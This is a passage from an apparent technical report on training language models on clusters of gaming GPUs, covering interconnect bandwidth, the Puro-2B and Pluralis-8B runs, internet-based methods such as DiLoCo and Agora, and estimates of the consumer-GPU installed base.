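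Latency adds a smaller delay, about 0.03 seconds per text. Each of the 40 layers needs four all-reduces of 14 steps, for a total of 2,240 steps, and each step takes 14.3 microseconds with the standard driver.

For data-center clusters, Narayanan and colleagues advise using tensor parallelism among the GPUs inside a server, where NVLink connects them, and pipeline parallelism across the slower links between servers. In a gaming cluster, even cards in the same server lack fast links. The Puro-2B group placed each pipeline on nearby cards in the same server so that its frequent small transfers had a short path.

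Data parallelism sends traffic between cards once per cycle, and the amount depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text. When Narayanan and colleagues trained a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 A100s, data parallelism used 13,000 GB/s between the two halves of the cluster, while pipeline traffic used 892 GB/s.

### Synchronizing a model with 13 billion weights

The gradients of a 13-billion-weight model take up 26 GB in a 16-bit format. The speeds measured for Puro-2B are "bus bandwidth", which counts all the data each card sends during an all-reduce. For n cards, that is 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the data, as the developer-forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains. Each of 24 cards therefore sends 49.8 GB to combine the gradients, and dividing that by the measured speed gives the time it takes.

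| Link | Speed | Time to combine the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 24 RTX 5090s, no direct transfer to the network adapter | 8.87 GB/s | 5.6 s |
| 24 RTX 5090s, with direct transfer | 19.93 GB/s | 2.5 s |
| NVLink on the H100, theoretical peak | 450 GB/s | 0.11 s |

The NVLink figure is a best case. NVLink joins only eight chips in an H100 server, so 24 H100s would also depend on the network between servers.

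A few seconds of synchronization matter less the longer the cards calculate between synchronizations. With 1,024 texts per weight update, the number used for Llama 2, the 24 cards would calculate for about 89 seconds, and synchronizing would add 6% to that time without direct transfer or 3% with it. With only 128 texts, the cards would calculate for 11 seconds, and synchronizing would add about 50% without direct transfer or 23% with it.

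A real run would differ somewhat because an RTX 5090 cannot hold the weights and gradients of the whole model. With one eight-card pipeline in each of the three servers, every card would hold an eighth of the gradients and combine them with those of its counterparts in the other two servers. Each server would then send about 35 GB through its network adapter, which would take at least 0.7 seconds at 50 GB/s.

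This arithmetic also explains why adding cards brings diminishing returns. If the batch size (the number of texts per update) stays the same, each card has less to calculate between synchronizations. When the Puro-2B run went from 24 to 96 cards with the same batch size, the time per cycle fell from about 12.9 seconds to 4.1, compared with 3.2 under perfect scaling. The speed per card dropped from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s, which Luo and colleagues attribute to gradient synchronization taking up a larger share of each cycle. Much slower links, such as home internet connections, require methods that synchronize far less often.

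### Power, cooling and card width

Gaming cards use much more electricity than the newest data-center chips for the same work. Matching the peak speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s, which draw 2.7 megawatts at their rated power, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about 20 cents per hour for each H100 replaced. That is small next to the $4.00 an hour it costs to rent an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. However, a large cluster of gaming cards would need a much bigger electricity supply and would be easier to notice.

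Heat and size are harder to price. Eight RTX 5090s in one server give off 4.6 kilowatts, about as much as three household heaters. Manufacturers design retail cards to sit alone in a desktop PC, so many are at least three slots wide and have fans that blow warm air back into the case. These cards don't fit side by side in servers built for two-slot cards. Both Tsinghua groups still managed to run eight cards per server. One solution is a converted card, which is a gaming GPU rebuilt with a slimmer server-style cooler.

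### Failures and missing support

In a large training run, one failed card can stop all the others. Sun and colleagues put the overhead from failures at no more than 5%. They base this on a recorded interval of about 12 hours between failures on a thousand A100s, and on software that saves copies of the training state in memory and can restart a run within a few minutes.

By this estimate, a cluster could tolerate less reliable cards. If it lost five minutes to each failure and failed every 12 hours, it would lose 0.7% of its time. If gaming cards failed ten times as often, the loss would be about 7%. Replacing each A100 with two RTX 4090s also doubles the number of cards that can fail. But neither Tsinghua group ran close to a thousand cards, and the published cost of Puro-2B covers only active training time and excludes failed runs, so it is weak evidence about reliability.

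Owners of gaming clusters also have to solve problems without NVIDIA's help. Luo and colleagues warn that anyone who modifies the drivers does so at their own risk. Even ordinary setups can fail. In the PyTorch forum thread *RTX 4090 2way cannot train model; it stuck*, a user reported that training worked on one RTX 4090 but froze on two. A respondent blamed some versions of NVIDIA's driver and said a corrected version was coming.

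Finding the fastest way to divide a model among the cards also takes work. Sun and colleagues tested many combinations and warn that the search grows with the size of the model and the cluster. The Puro-2B group found the same configuration as an exhaustive search with less work, by measuring how fast the card performed individual operations and choosing a configuration from the results. Problems like these are a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but a modest one for an organization that can hire experienced engineers.

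### How the gap changes with each generation

So far, when gaming cards have moved to a new version of PCIe, their link speeds have kept pace with NVLink's in relative terms. The link speeds below are totals for both directions.

| Data-center generation | NVLink per chip | Gaming card | PCIe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 900 GB/s | RTX 4090 | 64 GB/s | 14 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 1,800 GB/s | RTX 5090 | 128 GB/s | 14 |
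| Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | RTX 5090 | 128 GB/s | 28 |

The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's preliminary specifications. NVIDIA also says Rubin's NVLink is just over 14 times as fast as PCIe 6.0, so a future gaming card with PCIe 6.0 would bring the ratio back to about 14.

NVLink joins eight chips in an H100 server and 72 at full speed in a Rubin rack. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the 72 chips have 20.7 terabytes of fast memory between them, or about 288 GB each. That is nine times the memory of an RTX 5090, whereas the H100 had a little over three times that of an RTX 4090.

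NVIDIA promotes these racks for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialized parts. When those parts are on different chips, every chip has to exchange data with all the others at each mixture-of-experts layer. Training a large model of this kind on gaming cards would have the same difficulty as tensor parallelism. The widening gap matters less for small models that need only data and pipeline parallelism, because they gain much less from faster NVLink.

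## Models trained on clusters of gaming GPUs

Speed tests measure how fast gaming cards can train a model, but only a complete run shows that the model keeps learning for weeks and that the cards keep working. A complete run here means training a model from random weights on all its planned data, using gaming GPUs in one place. Fine-tuning or running a finished model doesn't count, nor do short speed tests such as Sun and colleagues' MEPipe runs.

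### Early neural networks on gaming cards

Some of the best-known early work in deep learning ran on gaming cards. In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes training such a network for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each.

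AlexNet had 60 million weights and did not fit on one card, so it was split across two, with half of its neurons on each. The halves exchanged data only at certain layers. The cards could read and write each other's memory directly, a kind of transfer that NVIDIA's driver now blocks on the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090.

A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) described a cluster of 64 gaming cards built from commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware. It had 16 servers, each with four 4 GB GTX 680s, connected by a 56-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand network. The team wanted to match a Google system that used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. According to The Register (2013), which cited Wired, Google's equipment cost about $1 million and the gaming cluster about $20,000.

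Three of the servers could train a network with more than a billion weights in a couple of days. All 16 trained one with 11.2 billion weights in about three days.

Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand because Ethernet was too slow. Copying the gradients of a network with 250 million weights would have taken at least 8 seconds over Ethernet, while a card could compute them in milliseconds per image. They also divided each picture among the cards, so that a card mostly needed data from its neighbours only along the edges of its patch. This worked because each neuron took input from only a small window of the picture. Language models lack this property because each token can depend on all the text before it.

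The bigger network performed slightly worse than one with 1.8 billion weights. Its best neuron for recognizing faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in the smaller network, and its best neuron for cats was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0%. By then the cluster could train larger networks than the available methods could put to use.

### Why large models moved to data-center chips

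Data-center cards soon offered more memory and better networking. *Deep Image* (2015), a paper on the Chinese company Baidu's image-recognition system, describes servers with four Tesla K40m cards, each with 12 GB of memory, three times as much as a GTX 680. The servers' network adapters could access the memory of cards in other servers without involving the processor.

Language models then outgrew gaming cards. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion weights in 96 layers. At 12 bytes per weight, a single layer would take about 22 GB, nearly all the memory of an RTX 4090, which went on sale two years later. Splitting each layer across several gaming cards would have required tensor parallelism, the method most hampered by slow links.

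*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the hardware used to train many models of that period. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 data-center chips, Google trained T5 on 1,024 of its own TPUs, and Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its Ascend 910 chips. Naver, a South Korean internet company, trained the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA on 1,024 A100s in 321 hours.

Small models were also trained on datacenter GPUs, even though they would fit on gaming cards. Luo and colleagues note that YuLan-Mini, a model with 2.4 billion weights, was trained on 48 A800s, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion, on 384 H100s.

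### How the Puro-2B run worked

Puro-2B is the clearest case of a return to gaming cards. Luo and colleagues trained it in two phases, starting the second from the weights the first produced.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 | |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 17.6 days |
| GPU-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
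| Computing cost | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |
| Speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s | |
| Pipelines | 12, with 2 stages each | 24, with 4 stages each | |

Phase 1 covered general text, nearly three quarters of it in English. Phase 2 used more mathematics and code, and moved from lower-rated to higher-rated text. The group then averaged the weights of six copies of the model saved near the end. They estimate that reaching the same quality with shuffled text and no averaging would have cost about $16,550. They also used a new optimizer, which they estimate reduced computation by 16%.

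Puro-2B processed about 700 tokens per weight during training. At the usual minimum of 20 tokens per weight, the same amount of computation would have trained a model with about 12 billion weights. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best use of the computation. They chose 2 billion weights partly because of the RTX 5090's memory and links, and partly because small models are cheap to run.

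### Why each card slowed down in the larger cluster

Spreading the same batch of 1,536 texts over four times as many cards lowered utilization from 73% to 59% of the card's peak for this mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

To reduce gradient traffic, Luo and colleagues split the model into four pipeline stages instead of two. This roughly halved the gradients that each card had to combine but left cards idle for longer. Each pipeline processed two texts at a time, or 64 pairs per cycle in Phase 1 and 32 in Phase 2. By the formula for pipeline idle time, the idle share rose from 1.5% in Phase 1 to 8.6% in Phase 2, which would explain about a third of the slowdown. Gradient synchronization, which Luo and colleagues name as the cause, presumably explains most of the rest.

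At the Phase 2 speed, the 96 cards did the work of about 17 H100s, assuming the H100s used the same number formats and reached 70% of their peak.

### How good the model is

Luo and colleagues tested Puro-2B and other small models on 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. The main comparisons are with Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The FLOP figures below again assume six operations per weight per token, or come from GPU-hours that Luo and colleagues derived from the same assumption.

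| Model | Average score | Training FLOP | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.1 | 6.5 × 10²² | $84,300 |
| Puro-2B, shorter run | 55.5 | 1.1 × 10²² | $4,370 |
| Puro-2B | 57.8 | 1.7 × 10²² | $6,890 |
| YuLan-Mini | 58.8 | 1.6 × 10²² | $48,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.7 | 1.7 × 10²³ | $216,800 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $478,600 |

Puro-2B beats Qwen2-1.5B by 2.7 points and trails Qwen2.5-1.5B by 2.9. Both Qwen models date from 2024 and have a quarter fewer weights than Puro-2B. Qwen3-1.7B, from 2025, scores well above Puro-2B but took about 22 times as much computation to train. The group did not check all of its training text for overlap with the benchmarks, so some of the scores could be too high.

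Puro-2B's low training cost comes only partly from the gaming cards. Qwen2-1.5B would cost about 12 times as much to train. Puro-2B needed roughly a quarter of the arithmetic, which explains a factor of nearly 4, and cheaper computing explains the remaining factor of about 3. Part of that factor of 3 comes from comparing an owner's costs with rental prices.

YuLan-Mini allows a better comparison of the hardware, because its training used almost the same amount of arithmetic as Puro-2B's and it reached a similar score. Luo and colleagues estimate that it took about 27,000 GPU-hours on A800s, compared with 22,514 on RTX 5090s for Puro-2B. The RTX 5090 did more work per hour, helped by FP8 arithmetic, which the older A800 does not support. For a model of this size, an RTX 5090 can fully replace a data-center chip two generations behind the newest.

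### What the $6,900 leaves out

The published cost covers one repeat of the final run. It excludes failed runs, the experiments used to choose data and settings, data preparation, evaluation and salaries, as well as processors, storage and networking.

The figure also does not include the upfront cost of the 96 cards. The cards alone would cost about $192,000 at the launch price and about $576,000 at November 2026 prices. At the higher price, still spread over five years, the run itself would cost about $9,000. Yanfu Investments, an investment firm, provided computing resources that allowed the group to expand from 24 cards.

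### Other complete runs

Few complete training runs on gaming cards have been published, and Puro-2B is much larger than the rest. The longest run by Schultheis and Alistarh would have taken about five days on four RTX 4090s at the speed they measured. They published the model's prediction error during training but no benchmark scores, so its usefulness is hard to judge. They estimate that training on 200 billion tokens would take the same four cards about five weeks.

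*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) covers five small language models built to study how such models learn. Training one of them took 2.1 weeks on four TITAN Xp cards, which were near the top of NVIDIA's consumer range in 2017, or 2.5 weeks on one RTX A6000 workstation card.

| Run | Cards | Weights | Training data | FLOP | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
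| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GTX 580 | 60 million | 1.2 million images, used repeatedly | at most 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5–6 days |
| Coates and colleagues (2013) | 64 GTX 680 | 11.2 billion | 10 million images, used repeatedly | at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 3 days |
| *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), per model | 4 TITAN Xp | about 124 million | 33 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 15 days |
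| Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) | 4 RTX 4090 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | about 5 days |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 24, then 96 RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²² | 17.6 days |

The limits for the two image networks assume every card ran at its best measured speed for the whole run. The language-model figures use the six-operations rule. For Puro-2B, multiplying the measured speeds by the GPU-hours gives nearly the same total, 1.66 × 10²².

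### The distance to the largest models

Companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish how much computation they used for training, so large open models are the nearest comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chips and tokens used to train several of them.

| Model | Chips | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of Puro-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100s | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 19 |
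| MiniMax-Text-01 | 1,500–2,500 H800s | 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 190 |
| Falcon-H1, 34 billion weights | 4,096 H100s | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 220 |
| Apertus-70B | 4,096 H200s | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 375 |

MiniMax-Text-01 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its figure counts only the 46 billion weights that process each token. The leading closed models of late 2026 presumably took considerably more to train than any model in the table.

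A rich buyer could afford enough gaming GPUs to match the raw arithmetic of a large training run. At 192 TFLOP/s per card, about 4,200 RTX 5090s could do the arithmetic of Apertus-70B in 90 days. But a cluster of that size would probably run more slowly. The 6 million GPU-hours listed for Apertus-70B imply about 290 TFLOP/s per H200, which is only 29% of the chip's 16-bit peak. If RTX 5090s also ran at 29% of their peak, finishing in 90 days would take about 8,400 of them. Each copy of the model would also fill the memory of at least 27 cards, not counting activations.

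### Where the published record stops

Puro-2B appears to be the largest model fully trained on gaming cards in one place. The larger Pluralis-8B was trained on cards connected over the internet. According to Luo and colleagues, earlier work on consumer GPUs dealt mainly with feasibility or speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic budgets, fits that description. Its hardware included servers with eight RTX 3090s each, connected by fast InfiniBand, but its results are estimated training times.

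Fully training a model with more weights looks feasible on existing clusters. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, their 64 RTX 4090s could train a 13-billion-weight Llama on 20 tokens per weight in about 32 days, and a 34-billion-weight one in about eight months. Luo and colleagues caution that a larger model would need a new design for memory and communication, and that the RTX 5090's memory could become the bottleneck.

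People may also have done more with gaming cards than published runs show. Luo and colleagues withheld the details of one driver modification because of NVIDIA's licence terms. A company training models on gaming cards faces the same terms and has less reason than a university to publish, so the lack of larger published runs is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

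## Training across gaming GPUs joined only by the internet

The gaming cards that trained Puro-2B shared one site and a fast network. An internet pool trains one model on cards in separate locations, joined by ordinary internet connections that are thousands of times slower. A Puro-2B server can send 400 gigabits per second, while *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites average upload speeds of 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China. Messages over the internet take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, rather than microseconds. The pooled cards also differ in speed and memory, and their owners can switch them off at any time.

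Large companies also spread training runs over several of their own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from community training over the internet. These companies have data-center chips and can pay for dedicated fiber, so their runs are weak evidence about training on gaming cards.

### Why ordinary training stalls

Suppose 24 people, each with an RTX 5090 and an average American connection, train the 13-billion-weight Llama with data parallelism. (This ignores, for now, that no single card could hold the model.) Each card has to send 49.8 GB per cycle to combine the gradients, which takes 2.5 seconds at the speed measured on the Puro-2B network and 1.9 hours at 57 megabits per second. With 1,024 texts per cycle, the calculation takes only 89 seconds. Training on 20 tokens per weight requires about 62,000 cycles, which would take about two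 months of calculation and nearly 14 years of sending.

Larger models take longer to train this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an estimate of about 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion weights.

Training also stalls when cards leave the pool. Standard training software fixes the list of participating cards at the start, and no cycle can finish until every card has sent its results. If one card disappears, the others wait until the software times out and restarts from the last saved copy. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that a pool whose members leave every few minutes would make little progress between restarts.

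### Synchronizing less often

The simplest remedy is to let participants work alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Every worker, which can be one card or a group of cards, starts from the same weights and receives its own share of the text.
2. Each worker trains alone for a fixed number of cycles, such as 500.
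3. Each worker sends the difference between its starting weights and its new ones.
4. A second optimizer applies the average of these differences to the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. All workers then continue from the result.

In the 14-year example, synchronizing every 500 cycles would cut the sending to about ten days.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers on a model with 150 million weights. It reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism trained on the same amount of text. Synchronizing every 1,000 cycles instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Their largest model had just 400 million weights. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most later studies also compared only prediction error and paid little attention to how well the finished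 models perform on tasks.

The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart. Rahman compares two copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. Training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If that trend continued to 10,000 copies, training would need six times as much computation for the same result. In Rahman's simulations, efficiency is 80% with two sites, 37% with 34 and 15% with 625. He fitted the simulations to experiments with at most 16 copies, so the figures for 34 and 625 sites are rough.

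DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak, because it still sends all the weights at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends one group of weights at a time while the cards keep training, and reports that this cuts the required bandwidth a hundredfold. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a later version that lets groups of chips train asynchronously, so a failure in one group does not stop the others.

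### Sending less each time

Participants can also compress their updates by storing each number in fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Both methods lose information, so the software usually keeps a running record of what it left out and adds it to the next update.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these techniques with DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations. Their software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Since participants synchronized once every 30 cycles, each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full 32-bit gradients every cycle.

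### Splitting the model between homes

With DiLoCo alone, every worker needs a complete copy of the model. A model with 8.6 billion weights takes 103 GB at 12 bytes per weight, so each worker needs at least four RTX 5090s. Workers with one gaming card each have to split the model between them.

Agora, a system built by the company Pluralis Research, trains a model across gaming GPUs by splitting it into pipeline stages connected over the internet. Without compression, the traffic would be far too heavy. The model Pluralis trained represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of 32-bit activations at each boundary between stages. Sending them would take 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while a typical card in the middle of the pipeline needed about 0.28 seconds for its calculation.

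Pluralis reduced this traffic by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the numbers that represent each token. Agora's layers can add only combinations of about 51 fixed patterns, so a stage sends roughly 51 numbers per token and the next stage rebuilds all 5,120 exactly. This makes the traffic 100 times smaller. The restriction also makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable weights where an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

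Several workers hold copies of each stage of the model. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, pass each text from stage to stage, choosing one worker at each. They send more texts to faster workers and skip workers that stop responding. This lets the pool combine cards of different speeds without slowing to the pace of the slowest.

Another approach puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different cards. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-weight model trained this way on 16 separate L40S cards, which are data-center chips with 48 GB of memory each.

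### Averaging without stopping

The copies of each stage still have to stay similar. Exchanging gradients makes every worker wait, because a gradient is useful only for the update it belongs to. Weights change slowly, so an average of them still works if it arrives a few updates late. In Agora, each worker updates its own weights from its own gradients. Every 20 updates, the copies of a stage average 5% of their weights in the background. They average a different 5% each time, cycling through all the weights every 400 updates.

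For a single layer, this cuts the traffic per round from about 10 gigabits to 0.5. Training continues during the exchange. When the average comes back, the worker subtracts the values it sent and adds the result to its current values, which preserves what it learned in the meantime.

A new worker usually starts with outdated weights. It only receives averages for 400 updates, then processes text for another 100 without influencing the other copies. At about 50 seconds per update, it takes roughly seven hours to start contributing fully. A worker that fails two of three averaging rounds removes itself from the run. Avraham and colleagues chose this rule after tests on a model with about a billion weights showed that learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the copies completed a round.

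### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The pool processed 500 billion tokens at a steady rate of about 170,000 per second. The 330 contributor nodes, each with a single GPU, joined 669 times and left 607 times in total. When many nodes left at once about two thirds of the way through, the prediction error rose briefly, then recovered without intervention.

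The run was open to the public, but a contributor needed a card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of host memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis also checked that the software was unmodified and admitted at most 60 contributors at a time. It received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them.

Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second, two to three times the average American upload speed, so an average home would not have qualified. The median contributor had a download speed of 703 megabits per second and 504 GB of host memory, which suggests that many of the cards were in servers.

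Of all the nodes that ever contributed, 55% used gaming cards (RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s), 22% used the L40S and 23% used workstation GPUs. Gaming cards made up about 49% of the cards connected at any one time in late May and 40% in late June, or 24 to 29 cards.

Pluralis ran another 44 nodes itself. It supplied all the cards for the first and last stages, which held 12 of the model's 32 layers, and four cards in each of the five middle stages. Its nodes also did the averaging, so that an unreliable contributor could not ruin a round. The speeds listed for the first and last stages match those of the RTX PRO 6000. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, it provided about 56% of the pool's peak computing power. Gaming cards supplied roughly an eighth of the pool's 16-bit peak of about 39,700 TFLOP/s, at 165 TFLOP/s for each RTX 4090 and 210 for each RTX 5090.

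### How efficient and how good the run was

Per unit of peak computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. The H100s themselves reached only about a third of their peak, by the six-operations rule. Pluralis-8B's utilization was 24%, compared with 59% to 73% for Puro-2B, so a card in the pool did less than half the work it might have done in a good gaming cluster.

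Much of the loss came from GPUs waiting. Those in the middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare cards there to replace any that left. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the entry requirement made no difference.

Avraham and colleagues judged the model by its prediction error, which ended at 2.41. A reference run on a dedicated cluster had slightly lower error, but covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates. Because the reference used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, the comparison shows that unreliable participants did little damage, but not how much the compression affected the error. In a smaller test, with about a billion weights, compressed training matched a centralized reference over some 10,000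 updates. Benchmark scores like those for Puro-2B would strengthen the evidence on quality.

### Covenant-72B and its data-center chips

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is more than eight times as large as Pluralis-8B, and its developers also let anyone join over the internet. It does not count as a gaming-GPU result because Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, which are data-center GPUs one generation newer than the H100. At the limit of 20 participants, that is at least 160 B200s.

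| | Puro-2B | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | cluster network | internet | internet | internet |
| Hardware at one time | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | about 100 mixed cards, 24–29 of them gaming GPUs | up to 112 H100s | up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each |
| Weights | 2 billion | 8.6 billion | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
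| FLOP | 1.7 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ |

INTELLECT-1 is an earlier internet run by the company Prime Intellect, in which approved participants used servers with eight H100s.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for the Llama model. Meta trained Llama-2-70B conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, but that model dates from 2023 and is a modest standard for comparison.

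Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of calculation, over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds look too low for the amount of data. Each participant's update is about 2 GB after 146-fold compression, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The reported time would fit if the limits were in megabytes, but downloads would then run at about 4 gigabits per second, far faster than an average home connection.

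### Prospects for larger models

Pipeline training over the internet should become easier in one respect as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation in each, so a card needs half as much bandwidth to stay busy. A 24 GB card could also hold several times the roughly 0.9 billion weights in each middle stage of Pluralis-8B, because Agora keeps the optimizer state in host memory.

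Adding cards is hard. The last stage slowed the whole Pluralis-8B pipeline, but Pluralis chose not to give it more workers because the additional copies would have drifted further apart. With more stages, each text has to pass through more machines, and larger stages take new workers longer to download. Nobody has yet shown how these problems trade off when training a model with 70 billion or more weights on gaming cards.

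Covenant-72B shows that a 72-billion-parameter model can be trained over the internet when every participant can hold the whole model in memory. With gaming GPUs, each participant would need a small cluster of at least 27 RTX 5090s, the same minimum as for Apertus-70B.

Epoch AI expects computing power to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. In December 2025 it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. Internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. The largest volunteer project so far, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, the network would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly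 40 times the computation used for Covenant-72B, if the volunteers' hardware could train a model without losing any speed.

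## How many gaming GPUs exist and how much training they could do

If computing power limits internet pools more than bandwidth does, as Epoch AI expects, the number of suitable cards matters a great deal. That number also limits the size of any cluster someone could build. Three quantities are easy to confuse: all the graphics cards in use, the small share with enough memory and speed to be useful for training, and the number a single buyer could gather.

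### All graphics cards in use

The largest published counts include the graphics circuits inside ordinary PC processors. One example is the 76.6 million graphics processors shipped in the third quarter of 2025, from Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025). For the same quarter, Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, counted only 12.0 million separate graphics cards for desktop PCs, worth $8.8 billion. They averaged about $730 each, so most buyers chose something far cheaper than an RTX 5090.

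Shipments have stayed near that level. The trade publication I-Connect007 reported 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. Peddie counted 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), which implies about 11.4 million for the first. That makes roughly 47 million cards in a year.

The installed base, the number of cards in use at one time, is harder to pin down, and Jon Peddie Research's forecasts of it have changed a lot. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (Jon Peddie Research, 2024) forecast 119 million cards for 2028. Nine months later, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (Jon Peddie Research, 2025) forecast 163 million for the same year. The latest forecast is 193 million by 2030. If a card lasts about four years, sales at the late-2024 pace would sustain some 130 million cards, and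 sales at the 2026 pace some 190 million. A range of 120 to 190 million is therefore reasonable for today.

### The cards useful for training

NVIDIA does not publish how many RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s it has sold. The best public evidence is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Valve asks a sample of Steam users for permission to record their computers' hardware, then publishes the share of surveyed computers that have each component.

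The RTX 4090 was in 0.62% of surveyed PCs in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China*, and in 0.96% according to Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU*, which also predates the RTX 5090's launch. In late 2025, the RTX 5060 Ti was the third most common card of the RTX 5090's generation, with a share of 1.20%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*, so the RTX 5090's share was lower.

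In November 2026, 2.32% of the surveyed PCs had a card with 24 GB of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). These cards include the RTX 4090 and older, slower ones such as the RTX 3090. Another 35% of the PCs had 8 GB cards, which can hold fewer than 0.7 billion weights at 12 bytes per weight.

The table applies these shares to an installed base of 119 to 193 million cards. It converts the result to H100-equivalents using each card's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and counts every 24 GB card as an RTX 4090.

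| Group | Share of Steam PCs | Cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.62–0.96% | 0.7–1.9 million | 0.12–0.31 million |
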